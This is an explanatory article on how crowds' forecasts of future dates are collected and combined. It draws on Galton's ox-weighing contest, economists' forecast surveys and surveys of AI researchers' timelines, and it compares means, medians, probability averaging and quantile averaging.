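# Crowd forecasts of future dates: averaging guesses, the wording of the question, and stated reasons

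## What a crowd forecast of a date is and how one is collected

A crowd forecast is a single forecast computed from many people's separate answers. The people may be specialists or members of the public, and they may forecast a quantity, such as next year's unemployment rate, or whether or when an event will happen. When the question is when, the answer is a date, such as the month in which inflation falls back below a target or the year in which machines can first do some piece of human work. Statisticians have studied how to combine many people's estimates for more than a century, and dates are an awkward special case of that problem.

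### The ox at Plymouth

In the best-known early example, a crowd guessed the weight of an ox. Competitors at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth paid sixpence for a card on which to write what a live ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The English statistician Francis Galton borrowed about 800 of the cards, discarded 13 as defective or illegible, and arranged the other 787 in order of size. In *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907), he reported a middle guess of 1,207 lb against a dressed weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 9 lb, or 0.8 percent. Individual guesses were much less reliable, with a quarter below 1,162 lb and another quarter above 1,236 lb.

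Galton had a political reason for choosing the median, which is the middle guess. He treated each card as a vote, and the median is the only figure that a majority of voters would not reject as too low or too high. In *Ballot Box*, a reply to a reader who had wanted the mean as well, Galton (1907) added a practical argument. Removing one guess moves the median by half a place in the ranking, but in a small group it may move the mean a long way. He wanted juries to set damages and councils to set grants by the median. In the same letter he reported that the mean of the 787 guesses was 1,197 lb.

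Galton's published figures contain small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and letters in the archive at University College London and found that the organiser had given the dressed weight as 1,197 lb and that the middle guess of the 787 was 1,208 lb. On the corrected figures, the median was 11 lb too high and the mean was exactly right. One contest is not enough evidence to tell whether the mean or the median is more accurate in general, and Galton had defended the median as fair between voters, which is a separate matter from accuracy.

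Another reader, F. H. Perry-Coste, objected that most competitors at such shows were butchers, farmers and other cattle men, so Galton had measured the opinion of experts and not of the people. Galton replied that there were too many entrants, and their worst guesses were too far off, for most of them to be experts. He admitted that he had no facts to test this with, and suggested that future cards include a line for the competitor's occupation.

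### What changes when the unknown is a date

The competitors in the contest Galton studied were guessing a weight that already existed and that a butcher would soon measure. Common sense limited how low or high they would guess. A future date can't be earlier than today, but it has no upper limit.

Suppose five people say how many years remain until some event, and answer 5, 10, 15, 20 and 100. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of people, is 30 years. The median is 15. Four of the five expect the event sooner than the mean because the answer of 100 raises it so much. In Plymouth the stray guesses were mostly low and pulled the mean 11 lb below the median, but guesses of future dates have more room to stray late than early.

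If the fifth person instead answers "never", the median is still 15 years, but the mean can no longer be calculated. "Never" is a sensible answer for many events, though it would have been an invalid guess for the ox. Leaving out the fifth person would give a mean of 12.5 years, but it would also exclude the only person who doubts that the event will happen.

Some survey designers avoid this problem by splitting the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that asked first for the probability that something would happen before 2100, and then for the year, assuming it did. Readers need to combine the two answers. If a person gives a 60 percent chance that the event happens before 2100, and even odds that it happens by 2050 if it does, their probability that it happens by 2050 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent.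 Quoting "2050" alone as the expected date would overstate how soon the person thinks the event will happen.

Date questions vary in how long they take to resolve, and some resolve quickly. In March 2026 the Kent Clark Center (2026), which polls economists, asked for the first month in which twelve-month core inflation in the United States would be below 2 percent, and each month's official figure either answers that question or leaves it open. Other questions concern events that may be decades away, so nobody can award a prize at the end of the week, as the organisers did at Plymouth, and forecasters get little chance to learn from their errors. The evidence also arrives unevenly, because a forecast of 2030 is shown to be wrong if the event has not happened by the end of that year, whereas a forecast of 2090 can be shown to be wrong before 2090 only if the event happens early.

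### Point forecasts and date distributions

Someone who answers "2045" has given a point forecast, a single number or year without a statement of uncertainty. A person who would be astonished by any year outside 2043 to 2047 can write it, and so can a person with hardly any idea. A date distribution carries more information: it is a person's probabilities that the event will have happened by each future year. Few people could draw the whole curve, so researchers usually ask for a few points on it. Three year-probability pairs from one imaginary person might look like this:

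| By the end of | Probability that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2090 | 90% |

The year at 50 percent, here 2045, is the median of this person's distribution. In this field, "median" can also mean the middle of many people's answers, and a headline such as "the median forecast is 2045" may combine both meanings. The person in the table is far less sure how late the date could be than how early, since the first two entries are 15 years apart and the last two are 45 years apart.

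If F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by year t, then F can never fall as t grows, because an event that has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2090. F doesn't have to reach 100 percent. If someone sees a 5 percent chance that the event never happens, their curve levels off at 95 percent.

A researcher can collect such pairs by giving a year and asking for the probability that the event happens by then (a fixed-years question), or by giving a probability and asking for the year by which it is reached (a fixed-probabilities question). Researchers face a similar choice when they collect forecasts of other quantities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, note that forecasting tournaments have commonly divided the range of possible outcomes into bins and asked for the probability of each bin. The alternative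 is to ask for quantiles, the values that a person thinks the outcome has, say, a 10 or 50 percent chance of falling below. In principle both formats reveal the same beliefs, but in practice the format changes people's answers.

Probabilities also make it possible to score forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70 percent chance each, about seven should occur. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster who answers 50 percent for every event in a set where half happen is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will happen.

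The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

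Both measures need a probability and a known outcome. A date distribution has an advantage over a point forecast here because its early entries can be scored without waiting for the later ones. If the event in the table has not happened by the end of 2030, the first entry gets a Brier score of 0.01, sixty years before the last entry is due. A forecast of just "2045" could not be scored in 2030. The early score is weak evidence about the later entries, because a person may be right that the event won't happen by 2030 and badly wrong about 2045.

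### Ways of collecting the answers

The simplest way to collect a crowd forecast is a one-off survey. Each person answers once, usually alone and without seeing the other answers, and the organiser combines them afterwards. Galton's cards were in effect a survey of this kind, though people paid a fee to enter.

In a repeated panel, a standing group answers questions at regular intervals, so a change in the forecast can reflect people changing their minds and not only a change in who replied. The longest-running examples come from economics. According to *Surveys of Professionals*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in the last quarter of 1968 and still runs every quarter, now under the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

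In the Delphi method, panel members stay anonymous and give estimates over several rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of the others' answers, often with reasons. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the average of the final-round estimates as the group's judgment.

Forecasting platforms are websites that keep questions open for weeks or years while participants enter probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Metaculus, one such platform, also employs selected "Pro Forecasters". During one respiratory disease season, these forecasters updated their forecasts and reasoning on threats such as avian influenza and measles, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received the results in monthly reports.

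A prediction market collects forecasts through trading instead of a questionnaire. Participants buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, for example one dollar, if an event happens by a stated date. A price of 30 cents is then a rough forecast of a 30 percent chance. The price combines the participants' forecasts without a separate step, but people who bring more money have more influence on it, contrary to Galton's principle of one vote each.

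### Three studies of AI and other long-range questions

Much of the recent evidence on crowd forecasts of dates comes from three projects. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues, up from two in 2022, and received answers from 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, about four times as many as the year before. That was 15 percent of the people they contacted, which is normal for a large survey of experts, but those who answered may differ from those who didn't.

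To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave most questions to random subsets of the respondents. For questions about when a milestone would be reached, half the respondents received the fixed-probabilities format and gave the number of years until they thought the chance of reaching it would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half received the fixed-years format and gave the chance of reaching it by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Nobody saw both formats. Each respondent thus supplied three year-probability pairs, to which the researchers fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative form of the gamma distribution. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, shape and scale, so it generally cannot pass exactly through all three points. It also always climbs towards 100 percent, so it cannot represent a respondent's belief that the event may never happen.

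Some of the milestones were narrow. There were 39 separate tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and each respondent dated four of them. Two milestones were general, and they matter for much of what follows:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines, working without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) is achieved when every occupation is fully automatable, which means that developers could build machines that do the whole job to a higher standard than people and at lower cost.

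Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A machine that could do a job therefore counts even if no employer has bought one. Only the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI were told to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. The 774 who forecast FAOL first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

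The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a plan to survey the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly over three years. The panel includes experts, members of the general public and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the panel has over 330 computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. Some of the superforecasters first proved themselves in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

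LEAP sends out new questions roughly every month, and forecasters give written reasons, or rationales, along with their numbers. The first wave ran in the summer of 2025 and the eighth from April 20 to May 11, 2026; 264 experts and superforecasters completed both, so the same people's answers can be compared nine months apart. The eighth wave included the split question about 2100 described above, which was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation and on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would arrive. This provides a way to settle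 the question but also requires panelists to guess other people's opinions.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and argued with each other about their forecasts. The experts included specialists in particular dangers and people who study existential risk in general. The tournament's best-known questions had the fixed-years form, such as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Others had much nearer dates, and in September 2025 the institute announced the first results on accuracy.

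## Why an average of guesses beats most single guesses, and when it does not

Suppose four people forecast the year of an event. They answer 2026, 2029, 2034 and 2045, and the event happens in 2030. The average guess is 2033.5, which is 3.5 years too late. The individual guesses miss by 4, 1, 4 and 15 years, or 6 years on average, so using the average was better than picking one guess at random. Part of this advantage is arithmetic and exists for any set of guesses. The size of the advantage depends on whether people tend to make the same mistakes, and forecasters of the same event often do.

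### The diversity prediction theorem

The arithmetic is an identity that Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, call Page's diversity prediction theorem, after Scott Page's 2007 book *The Difference*:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their average. It measures how much people disagree with each other, and it doesn't depend on the true answer.

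The proof takes a few lines. Let G be the true value, m the average of the guesses and g one person's guess. That person's error, g − G, is the sum of (g − m) and (m − G). Squaring the sum gives

(g − G)² = (g − m)² + 2(g − m)(m − G) + (m − G)²

Averaging each term over all the members turns the first term on the right into the variance. The middle term becomes zero because the distances of guesses above and below their average cancel. The last term is the same for every member, so it remains the squared error of the average. The members' average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the average, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

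For the four guesses above, the figures are:

| Guess | Squared error (truth is 2030) | Squared distance from the average (2033.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16 | 56.25 |
| 2029 | 1 | 20.25 |
| 2034 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 2045 | 225 | 132.25 |
| Average of the column | 64.5 | 52.25 |

The squared error of the average is 3.5², or 12.25, which is 64.5 − 52.25.

A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses, and it is smaller whenever at least two people disagree. The theorem does not guarantee that the average beats any particular person's guess. The person who said 2029 was off by only one year and beat the average easily.

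The average need not even beat most of the members. If the fourth person had said 2065 instead of 2045, the average would have been 2038.5, or 8.5 years late, and the other three people would all have been closer. The theorem still holds (72.25 = 314.5 − 242.25), because the fourth person's miss of 35 years makes the members' average squared error very large. Writers on the subject often claim more than the theorem proves. For example, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Measuring the Crowd Within Again* that a crowd of independent guessers will beat most of its own members. That is often true, but it does not follow from the theorem.

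A more diverse group is not necessarily more accurate, though some readers conclude that it must be because the theorem subtracts the variance. Reia and Fontanari reject this reading because changing the variance also changes the members' errors. Replacing 2045 with 2065 raised the variance from 52.25 to 242.25 but made the average much worse.

### Bracketing

Squared errors give extra weight to large misses. When error is instead measured in years, averaging two guesses helps only if they fall on opposite sides of the true date. Larrick and Soll (2006) called this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*.

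Suppose the true date is 2030. The guesses 2026 and 2034 each miss by 4 years, but one is early and the other late, so their average is exactly right. The guesses 2034 and 2045 are both late, by 4 and 15 years, and their average, 2039.5, misses by 9.5 years. Choosing between these two guesses by coin toss would also miss by 9.5 years on average. Here averaging only removes the risk of the 15-year miss, which lowers the squared error from a mean of 120.5 for the two guesses to 90.25 for their average.

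The same applies to larger groups. If the event in the example had happened in 2025, all four people would have guessed too late, and the average of their guesses would have missed by 8.5 years, the same as the average of their individual misses. Nobody can check whether the guesses fall on both sides of the true date until the event happens or most of the guessed years have passed.

Larrick and Soll's experiments showed that people commonly make the opposite mistake and think that an average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the average judge. For *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a draft paper, Mannes, Soll and Larrick told 96 adults about five people who forecast attendance at a series of films and whose average errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 answered 30. That would be right only if, for each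 film, the five forecasts were all too high or all too low.

### Correlated errors and shared bias

Guesses are less likely to bracket the truth if the people making them tend to err in the same direction. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, r, which is 0 when one person's error gives no information about another's and 1 when their errors rise and fall together exactly. Suppose each person's guesses have a typical error of s years (strictly, a standard deviation), and every pair of people has the same correlation r. The variance of the average of n guesses is then

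s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the guesses, which contains n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², two for each pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average. As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change.

With s = 10 years, the typical error of the average, which is the square root of the variance, falls as follows:

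| Number of people | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 | 5.8 years | 7.3 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 100 | 1.0 years | 5.5 years |
| 2,778 | 0.2 years | 5.5 years |

The last row uses the number of AI researchers who answered the 2023 ESPAI survey. The values of s and r are invented, but whenever r is above zero, adding more people cannot bring the typical error below a floor, which here is 10 × √0.3, or about 5.5 years. A very large survey can therefore measure its respondents' average opinion precisely and still be years away from the right date.

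The same formula can express how many independent people a group is worth. The paper *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives this number as n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. At r = 0.3, a hundred people are worth 3.3 independent ones, and adding thousands more hardly changes that.

The first few people improve the average most. Whatever the value of r, three people remove two thirds of the variance that averaging can remove, and ten remove nine tenths. Mannes and colleagues trace the finding of diminishing returns to a 1978 paper by Robin Hogarth, who showed that the accuracy of an average depends on both the members' expertise and the independence of their errors. They add that a less expert panel can therefore beat a more expert one. For example, if ten people have a typical error of 15 years and their errors are unrelated, the formula gives their average a typical error of 4.7 years. If people have a typical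 error of 10 years but their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of their average stays above 4.7 years however many people are included.

The calculation so far assumes that, over many questions, the group guesses too early as often as too late. If it consistently leans one way, that bias adds to the error. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, and averaging does not reduce the constant bias. If the group in the table with r = 0.3 also guessed 6 years too late on average, its squared error would settle at about 36 + 30 = 66, for a typical error of 8.1 years. It takes a record of many questions to separate a lasting bias from a mistake that everyone happened to make on one question.

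Averaging does not remove an error that guessers share. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses about 1.2 million guesses from promotions that the Holland Casino chain ran in the Netherlands in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a transparent container, and each year the closest guessers shared €100,000. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips. The geometric mean of that year's 407,622 guesses, an average that limits the influence of huge numbers, was 41,278, or 86 percent too high. In the two earlier years it was 19 and 32 percent too low. With so many guesses, the random errors in individual guesses almost entirely cancelled out, so nearly all of the remaining error was shared. The 2015 average beat only about half of the individual guesses.

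### A test on economic forecasts

The Survey of Professional Forecasters runs every quarter, so it is a better test of how often averaging works than one memorable contest such as Galton's. Economists forecast figures such as gross domestic product (GDP) for the current quarter and each of the next four, and official statistics later show who was closest. The questions ask for quantities, not dates, but the theorem and the formula for correlated errors apply to both.

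Reia and Fontanari treated each set of economists' forecasts of one figure as a contest between the economists and the mean of their forecasts. Across 8,650 contests, the mean beat every economist in 1.7 percent and most of them in 66.8 percent. The mean did worse on harder questions. For GDP before adjustment for inflation, it beat most economists in 73 percent of contests about the current quarter and 66 percent of those about four quarters ahead. In one contest with 39 economists, about 85 percent of them beat the mean because four of them submitted wildly wrong figures.

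For comparison, Reia and Fontanari simulated forecasters who disagreed as much as the real economists but whose errors were independent and centred on the true figure. The simulated forecasters' mean beat every member in 16.3 percent of contests and most members in 99.8 percent. In 85 percent of the real contests, the economists' mean was further from the truth than would be plausible if their errors were independent and unbiased. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the forecasts are biased, and that crowds have their reputation because people remember their successes and forget their failures.

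The first conclusion needs care because the simulation removed both constant bias and correlated errors. Economists who all read the same statistics could be too high together one year and too low together the next. They would have no lasting bias but would still look biased in each contest. Asking them separately doesn't prevent this, since people can make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers.

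Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, extended the analysis to 15,455 contests. Many of the forecasts were the same as before, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. The mean again beat most of the economists in 67 percent of contests. It beat all of them in 1.5 percent, and the median did so in 2.6 percent. Unlike the mean, the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the group. If the truth is above the median, for example, everyone who guessed below the median is further away.

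Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also found that the mean and the median each missed by about 20 percent on average, compared with 22 percent for an economist picked at random and 15 percent for the winner of each contest. ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past values, missed by 31 percent. They repeat the earlier conclusion that selective attention most likely explains the crowd's reputation.

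The crowd's failure to beat the winner is a weak criticism, because nobody knows in advance who will win, and even the ideal simulated crowd lost to its best member in about five contests out of six. The comparison of 20 percent with 22 percent is a stronger criticism because it suggests that averaging hardly helps, but the 20 percent figure comes mostly from a minority of hard contests. The crowd was within 5 percent of the truth in 58 percent of contests, and at least three quarters of its total error came from the 28 percent in which it missed by more than 10 percent.

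Mannes and colleagues had found a larger benefit in the same survey. They used about 28,000 forecasts of six indicators, made six months ahead between 1969 and 2009. For each period, they divided the error of the average forecast by the average error of the individual forecasters, so that easy and hard periods counted equally. By this measure, the average forecast's error was 21 percent smaller than the average individual error. In 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things like temperatures, distances and prices, it was 37 percent smaller.

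These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much error the members shared. If any lasting bias counts as part of r, the formula for a panel of a few dozen people gives an r of about 0.6 for a 21 percent reduction and about 0.4 for a 37 percent reduction. When r is 0.6, averaging a panel of any size reduces error less than averaging two independent forecasters would. Averaging the economists' forecasts was still better than picking one at random, but adding more economists would have improved the average very little.

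Selective attention cannot fully explain the crowd's reputation, because crowds also do well on large sets of questions. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* describes an online experiment with 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas and more than 500,000 responses. Across all the questions, the crowd did better than the average individual, though the results varied substantially.

The amount of disagreement in a crowd is a poor guide to when it is likely to be wrong. In Reia and Fontanari's contests, the mean tended to be less accurate when the economists disagreed more, but the relation was weak (a rank correlation of 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for four quarters ahead). Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel would perform.

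### One person guessing twice

People can also improve their accuracy by averaging their own guesses, an effect researchers call the wisdom of the inner crowd. In an experiment reported in 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked all eight again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two answers was more accurate than either answer alone, especially after the three-week gap.

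Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a similar test on the blog's readers. Nearly 7,000 people guessed the distance from Paris to Moscow, which is 2,486 km, twice in the same survey. Their first guesses were off by 918 km on average and their second guesses by 967 km. Averaging each person's two guesses reduced the error to 916 km, while averaging the guesses of two different people reduced it to 714 km. The 2 km gain from a person's own second guess became a loss when the blog's author used the geometric mean instead, and he warned that a single question could not settle which method was right.

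Van Dolder and van den Assem explain the difference by dividing the error of a guess into three parts: the bias that everyone shares (μ), a lasting lean peculiar to the person (with variance τ²), and variation from one guess to the next (with variance σ²). If there is no learning between guesses, the expected squared errors are:

- for the average of one guess each from T people, μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T
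- for the average of t guesses from one person, μ² + τ² + σ²/t

Averaging guesses from more people reduces every part of the error except the bias they share. Averaging repeated guesses from one person reduces only the variation between those guesses, so that person's own bias also remains. Setting the two expressions equal and letting t grow without limit shows that the average of endless guesses from one person is as accurate as the average of one guess each from 1 + σ²/τ² people, where σ² is the variance within one person's guesses and τ² is the variance of personal biases across people.

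In the casino data, this figure was between 1.46 and 1.57 people for players who made at least five guesses, after removing the effect of learning. The personal lean therefore had about twice the variance of the passing variation. Allowing unlimited time between guesses raised the estimate to between 1.75 and 1.99.

Waiting helped because the second guess became less like the first. When players entered both guesses at once, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and the two guesses were on opposite sides of the true number about 15 percent of the time. When several weeks passed, the correlation dropped to about 0.5, and the guesses were on opposite sides more than 25 percent of the time. The reduction in squared error from averaging grew from 16–18 percent to about 30 percent. The players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. Van Dolder and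 van den Assem also note that Steegen and colleagues' preregistered replication of the 2008 experiment found no benefit from delay.

A forecaster might try to offset the personal lean by working out the answer in several ways. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports a comparison in which people estimated statistical correlations. Using more than one method made a single expert more accurate, but adding experts generally helped much more.

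Experts may gain the least from averaging their own repeated guesses. In *How the Wisdom of Crowds, and of the Crowd Within, Are Affected by Expertise* (2021), 63 people looked at between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and guessed how many there were, ten times for each of six quantities. Averaging one person's guesses helped, and averaging different people's guesses helped more. Another 62 people did the same task after 12 practice rounds in which they learned the right answers. Practice cut the squared error of their first guesses to about a fifth, but it made each person's guesses so alike that averaging them did not help. Averaging different people's guesses still helped, although the crowd's answers remained biased.

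## How many different dates are combined into one

Suppose four people guess that an event will happen in 2030, 2032, 2035 and 3000. The mean is about 2274, which is more than two centuries from any of the guesses. The median is 2033.5.

Real surveys also receive very late answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw answers to the 2023 ESPAI survey of AI researchers. Some of the researchers said how many years it would take for full automation of labor (FAOL) to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely:

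| Chance of FAOL | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years | about 508,000 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years | about 784,000 years |
| 90% | 35 years | 100 years | 500 years | about 1,010,000 years |

Only about half of the 774 people who forecast FAOL received this format, so a single answer of 200 million years would be enough to produce the mean in the first row. Someone might enter such a number as a joke, or to express "never" in a box for a number of years.

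### Adding experts to an averaged point forecast

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that wild errors are a normal feature of experts' point forecasts. On this view, deleting the few answers that caused the half-million-year mean would not fix the underlying problem. Cooke recommends that analysts instead ask experts for probability distributions and combine those.

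His argument depends on what statisticians call a fat or heavy tail, meaning that extreme values occur often enough to keep shifting the average. He illustrates it with a thousand random numbers between 0 and 1. Their running average (the average of the first two, then the first three, and so on) soon settles down. When he replaces each number with its reciprocal, so that 0.1 becomes 10 and 0.001 becomes 1,000, the running average jumps whenever a tiny number comes up and never settles. Collecting more numbers does not help, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an enormous value.

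Cooke's 2025 conference paper looks for this pattern in 40 expert panels, each with at least ten experts and ten questions with known answers. In total, 698 experts made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities. For each quantity, an expert gave the values that the truth had a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, and Cooke used the middle value as the expert's point forecast. He measured performance in two ways:

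- Relative error is the distance between the forecast and the truth, divided by the truth. A forecast of 300 for a true value of 100 has an error of 2.
- Statistical accuracy tests the three values together. They divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. The score is the probability that a forecaster with correct probabilities would stray from these rates by at least as much as the expert did, so a score near zero is bad.

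The running average of the 10,189 relative errors did not settle. Relative error becomes very large when the true value is close to zero, so Cooke also looked at the panels' averaged forecasts for the 535 quantities with a true value of at least 0.1. The average error of these forecasts still grew as he included more of them. Larger panels tended to have worse averaged point forecasts, but their members tended to have better statistical accuracy.

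Cooke acknowledges that none of these relationships with panel size was strong. The panels also answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the same panel recruited more people. In an earlier paper he noted that better-funded studies can afford both more experts and more test questions, and funding might affect accuracy in other ways.

His finding is consistent with the diversity prediction theorem, which guarantees that the squared error of an average is no larger than the average squared error of the members. Cooke shows that the same holds for relative error. But the guarantee applies only to an average and the people who produced it, so a larger group can still have a larger error. Suppose the truth is 100 and two experts say 90 and 120. Their average is 105, a relative error of 0.05, while their own errors average 0.15. If a third expert says 10,000,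 the average forecast rises to about 3,403, an error of 33.03. The members' errors now average 33.10, so the guarantee still holds, but the third expert has made the error of the average forecast hundreds of times larger.

Combining whole distributions limits this damage. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared the average of experts' medians with the median of their averaged probability distributions, using 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. The average of medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the averaged distributions. They call this a 46 percent improvement from pooling, but it is a reduction in error of about 32 percent. When they gave more weight to experts who had done well on test questions, the ratio rose to 1.65, a reduction in error of about 39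 percent.

In one of these studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200. A single expert's forecast, however extreme, can change the pooled probability at any value by at most 1/48.

Some published figures make the difference look much larger. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports an average relative error of 1,472 for the averaged medians and 3.8 for the medians of the pooled distributions. But the first figure has a standard deviation of about 33,300 across 569 forecasts, so a single forecast must account for at least about nine tenths of the total error. The geometric means, 0.63 and 0.43, are a better guide to the usual benefit because they limit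 the influence of such cases. The comparison also leaves out the median of the experts' point forecasts, which would limit the effect of a wild answer much as pooling does. Cooke's evidence against averaging point forecasts is therefore stronger than his evidence against combining them at all.

Not all forecasts have such heavy tails. The economists in Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's contests knew roughly how large the next quarter's GDP would be, which ruled out answers wrong by a factor of a thousand. Guesses about a distant date have no such limit on how late they can be, as the ESPAI figures show.

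### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

If each person supplies a probability distribution over dates, there are two natural ways to average them. Each distribution can be drawn as a rising curve, with years along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side. Averaging probabilities means taking the average height of the curves at each year. Averaging years, also called quantile averaging, means taking the average of the years at which the curves reach each probability. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes averaging probabilities as the most widely used way to combine probability forecasts.

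Suppose A expects an event soon and B expects it much later. Joining each person's three points with straight lines gives these results:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
| B | 2040 | 2070 | 2150 |
| Average of the years | 2035 | 2052.5 | 2097.5 |
| Average of the probabilities | about 2031 | about 2044 | between 2130 and 2150 |

The third row gives midpoints. For example, halfway between 2035 and 2070 is 2052.5. In the last row, the 50 percent point is the date when A's and B's probabilities average 50 percent, so they must add up to 100 percent. In 2040, A's probability is 70 percent and B's is 10 percent, which add up to 80 percent. Between 2040 and 2045, A's rises by 4 percentage points a year and B's by about 1.33, so the total reaches 100 percent after 3.75 years, late in 2043. A's probability is then 85 percent and B's is 15 percent. The 90 percent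 point is a range because it depends on how A's curve continues after 2045, which A did not say.

Averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement between A and B in the combined distribution, which starts almost as early as A's and may continue almost as late as B's. This suits a reader who thinks that either A or B is right but can't tell which. Averaging years gives a distribution halfway between theirs. Its 10 and 90 percent points are 62.5 years apart, the average of A's 15 years and B's 110. If B moved all three dates 50 years later, that gap would still be 62.5 years, even though A and B would disagree much more.

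Cooke's 2022 paper proves a more general version of this. Averaging probabilities gives a distribution whose variance equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, so disagreement about the date widens the distribution. Averaging years gives a distribution whose variance is never larger than the average of the individual variances and does not depend on how far apart the individual means are. In an extreme example from the paper, one expert is 90 percent sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90 percent sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging their limits gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

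Some statisticians nevertheless prefer quantile averaging. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods always give distributions with the same mean and that quantile averaging gives the narrower one. They tested both on economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better even when the average of the probabilities was already overconfident, though one would expect a narrower distribution to make overconfidence worse.

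Cooke found the opposite in his 49 studies. He tested each combined forecast for statistical accuracy at the usual 5 percent threshold. Averaging quantiles failed the test in 28 studies, and averaging probabilities failed in 2. This may be partly because the economists were forecasting familiar quantities from the same official statistics, while the experts in Cooke's studies often gave ranges that did not overlap. Forecasts of distant dates can be similarly far apart, as with A and B, and averaging the years then hides most of the disagreement.

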